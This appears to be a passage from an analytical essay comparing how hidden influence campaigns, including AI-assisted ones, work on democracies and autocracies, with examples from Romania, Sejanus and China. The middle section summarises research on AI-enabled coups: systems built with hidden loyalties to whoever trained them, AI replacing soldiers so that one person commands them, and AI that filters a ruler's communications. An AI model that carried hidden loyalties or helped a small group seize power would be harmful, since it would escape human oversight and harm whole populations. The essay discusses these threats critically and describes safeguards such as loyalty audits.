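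Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how a democracy can respond to hidden influence and what harm the response can do. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, unexpectedly won the first round in November. Intelligence documents then described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. The Constitutional Court cancelled the election on December 6, two days before the second round, and voters chose a different president in May 2025. The court prevented a possibly manipulated result from taking effect. But nobody knows how many votes the campaign changed, and the cancellation led many Romanians to distrust the process, which is the kind of damage Farrell and Schneier describe.

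### The two regimes compared

The table compares a consolidated democracy with a personalist autocracy as targets for someone who wants a particular policy.

| | Consolidated democracy | Personalist autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| People to persuade | Everyone whose agreement a law needs, or one official where the law lets that official act alone | The ruler and the aides who control access; perhaps the engineers or foreign suppliers who run the ruler's AI |
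| Access | Fairly open to lobbyists, donors, journalists and voters, but rivals have it too | Closed to most outsiders; very valuable to the few who have it |
| Detection | Journalists, opponents and courts look for hidden influence, but often find it after the decision | Rivals near the ruler may notice; the public seldom learns of it |
| Adoption | At once for an order; from a day to several years for a law | At once when the ruler decides, though the ruler may ignore the issue for years |
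| Implementation | Officials can object openly, and failures tend to become public | Officials may delay, pretend to obey or hide failures |
| Reversal | Courts can strike the policy down; repealing a law usually takes the same agreement as passing it | The ruler or a successor can reverse it at once, but nobody else can make them |

Access to decision-makers probably makes the largest difference for most campaigns. A foreign company with no contacts in a dictator's circle may have almost no chance of persuading him, even if his state has few veto players. In a democracy, the same company could still hire lobbyists to approach dozens of legislators. For someone the dictator already trusts, the autocracy is by far the easier target.

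A democracy that exposes a hidden influence campaign may still have to go through a court or a legislature to undo the result, whereas a dictator who discovers the deception can cancel the policy the same day and imprison the person responsible.

### Changing one policy and gaining lasting control

Lasting control over a ruler is harder than winning a single policy decision, because it requires winning every later decision that matters and keeping rivals away from the ruler. Even Sejanus, Harari's own example, managed this for only about five years. According to the historian Josephus, Antonia, the sister-in-law of the emperor Tiberius, sent him a letter on Capri accusing Sejanus of plotting. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. To stay in control, Sejanus would have had to block every such message. An AI that filtered all of a ruler's communications might do better, but the ruler could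 still talk to someone in person.

In a democracy, elections make lasting control even harder, because the persuaded leader will eventually leave office. Someone who wanted permanent power would have to stop the elections, which has always required many people's help. South Korea's martial law failed in 2024 partly because some soldiers were reluctant to enforce it. A coup fails if enough soldiers and civil servants refuse to take part, even though they are not veto players in the constitutional sense.

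Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this informal veto, even in established democracies. Their concern is AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, describes three ways in which it could help a small group seize power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
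- Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later uses, including military ones.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or take over weapons by hacking.

Hidden loyalties connect this account to Harari's. A ruler might replace his generals with machines because he thinks the machines are loyal to him, when in fact they obey whoever trained them. He would then have removed the people most likely to notice the deception or resist it.

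Armed forces still consist mainly of people, so this remains a risk for the future. Steckler (2026) thinks in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many in AI safety suggest. But Steckler is writing about AI that turns against governments, and a president who commands the army would start from a much stronger position.

To reduce the risk, Forethought recommends that AI developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to their most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would replace some of the vetoes that human soldiers now provide. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while seizing power.

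In a personalist autocracy, loyal machines would mainly weaken the ruler's allies. A ruler who no longer feared a coup could adopt policies his generals hated, so persuading him would have larger and longer-lasting effects. In a democracy, the courts and the legislature would keep their formal powers but might have nobody left to enforce their decisions.

### Party-led autocracies and weakened democracies

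Regime type alone is a poor guide to the political effects of AI, and many states fall between a consolidated democracy and a one-person dictatorship. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that these effects depend on how AI is adopted, how capable a state's institutions are and how strong its civil society is.

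China has a dominant leader, but also a large party and a bureaucracy that was able to push back against Zero Trust. Private companies build its best AI models, and several agencies oversee those companies. Since 2022, large platforms have had to register details of their recommendation algorithms and update the filing when a system changes. A company that secretly altered its system to influence the leadership would have to get past these reviews as well as the leader's staff, but the oversight also gives more officials a chance to interfere.

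A party-led autocracy can still change course very quickly. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a pattern in which China's authorities tighten control until it provokes a backlash and then loosen it abruptly, as they did with the Covid restrictions. Someone campaigning against the restrictions might have achieved nothing for years before the authorities lifted them for other reasons, and an observer could easily have credited the campaign.

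A weakened democracy may be the easiest target for anyone seeking a quick change of policy. Its leader is still fairly easy to meet, as leaders in democracies usually are, but its legislature now does little to stop the leader. The United States has moved in this direction since 2025, as the decisions on tariffs and Nvidia's chips suggest. Hungary went further under Viktor Orbán, whose party could even change the constitution.

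Lasting control is harder to secure while elections continue. Since Orbán's defeat in April 2026, anyone who had spent years winning his trust has had to start again with Péter Magyar.
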